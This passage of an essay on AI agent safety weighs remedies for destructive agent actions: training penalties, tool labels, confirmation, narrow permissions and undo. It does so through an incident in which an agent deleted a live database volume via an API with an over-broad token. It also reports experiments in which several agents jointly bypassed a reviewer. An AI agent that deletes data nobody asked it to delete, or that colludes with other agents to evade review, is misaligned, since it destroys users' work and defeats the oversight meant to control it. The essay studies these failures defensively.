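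*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues against judging a model's alignment by tests on everyday tasks. It describes Sol as much worse than Anthropic's models in browsing and workplace settings, so part of Astra's improvement reflects a poor starting point.

Many of these results also only compare a model with an earlier one, without giving a rate per task. Even a real improvement may not reduce the number of accidents. If destructive actions become half as common per task but people give agents four times as many tasks, there will be twice as many accidents.

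### What each remedy needs someone to foresee

The available remedies differ in how much foresight they require and who must have it. The last column applies each remedy to Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion.

| Remedy | What someone has to foresee | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | The developer: which kinds of action do harm | The penalty would have had to cover deletions sent as web requests |
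| Labels on tools | The toolmaker: what each tool can do | Railway would have labelled volume deletion as destructive |
| Confirmation | The user: what will happen after a "yes" | Crane could have refused |
| Limited permissions | The owner: what access the task needs | The token would have worked only for web domains |
| Undo and backups | Only that something may go wrong | Crane could have restored the volume himself |

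The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that these labels are only advisory, and cite a census of 98,291 tools that found them common but too coarse. A label also describes the tool rather than what it acts on, so a command that deletes volumes has the same label whether the volume is a test one or a live one.

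Checking each action separately would be more precise. Choudhury and colleagues describe a rule that lets an agent make an edit outside its task only if a reliable check finds that no third party will be worse off. They prove that this rule prevents harm if the reviewer's decisions and the agents' ordinary edits are also safe, but they did not test it. The plan-screening agent uses the same method, which requires a great deal of foresight because the check has to account for everyone the edit could affect.

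Asking for confirmation leaves the user to judge whether an action is safe. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or a request to type the volume's name. That would probably have been enough at PocketOS, because nobody wanted any volume deleted. In other cases, a user who sees only a volume's code number may not know what is on it, so the prompt should state the consequence, such as the loss of three months of bookings. Frequent prompts are also easy to approve out of habit. If an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is dangerous, the user will see a dangerous one about every 20 days.

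Limits on an agent's permissions do not depend on the model's judgement or the user's attention. Crane argues that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits. But the owner has to know what access a task will need, and a limit that is too tight stops the work. Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way to create a Railway token gave it more access than necessary. A narrow token also gives little protection if the agent can find a broader one in another file.

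Permissions set for each agent separately can also fail when agents act together. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, every agent stayed within its own permissions, and together they bypassed the reviewer. Limiting each agent to the files its current task requires would prevent this, but it would also block the safe favours.

An undo option is the safeguard that requires the least foresight. Before the incident, a deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, but one made through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to both. This change to the environment keeps the old state reachable for two days, whichever agent deletes the volume and whatever that agent predicted.

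Undo only helps if somebody notices the damage in time. The loss of a whole database is obvious within minutes, but one wrong booking may go unnoticed for weeks. Undo also cannot recall an email that people have read or a password that has leaked, and it may not recover a payment. These actions need a check beforehand, so EffectWorld's rule of asking the user before each one is a sensible default, even though it takes up the user's time.
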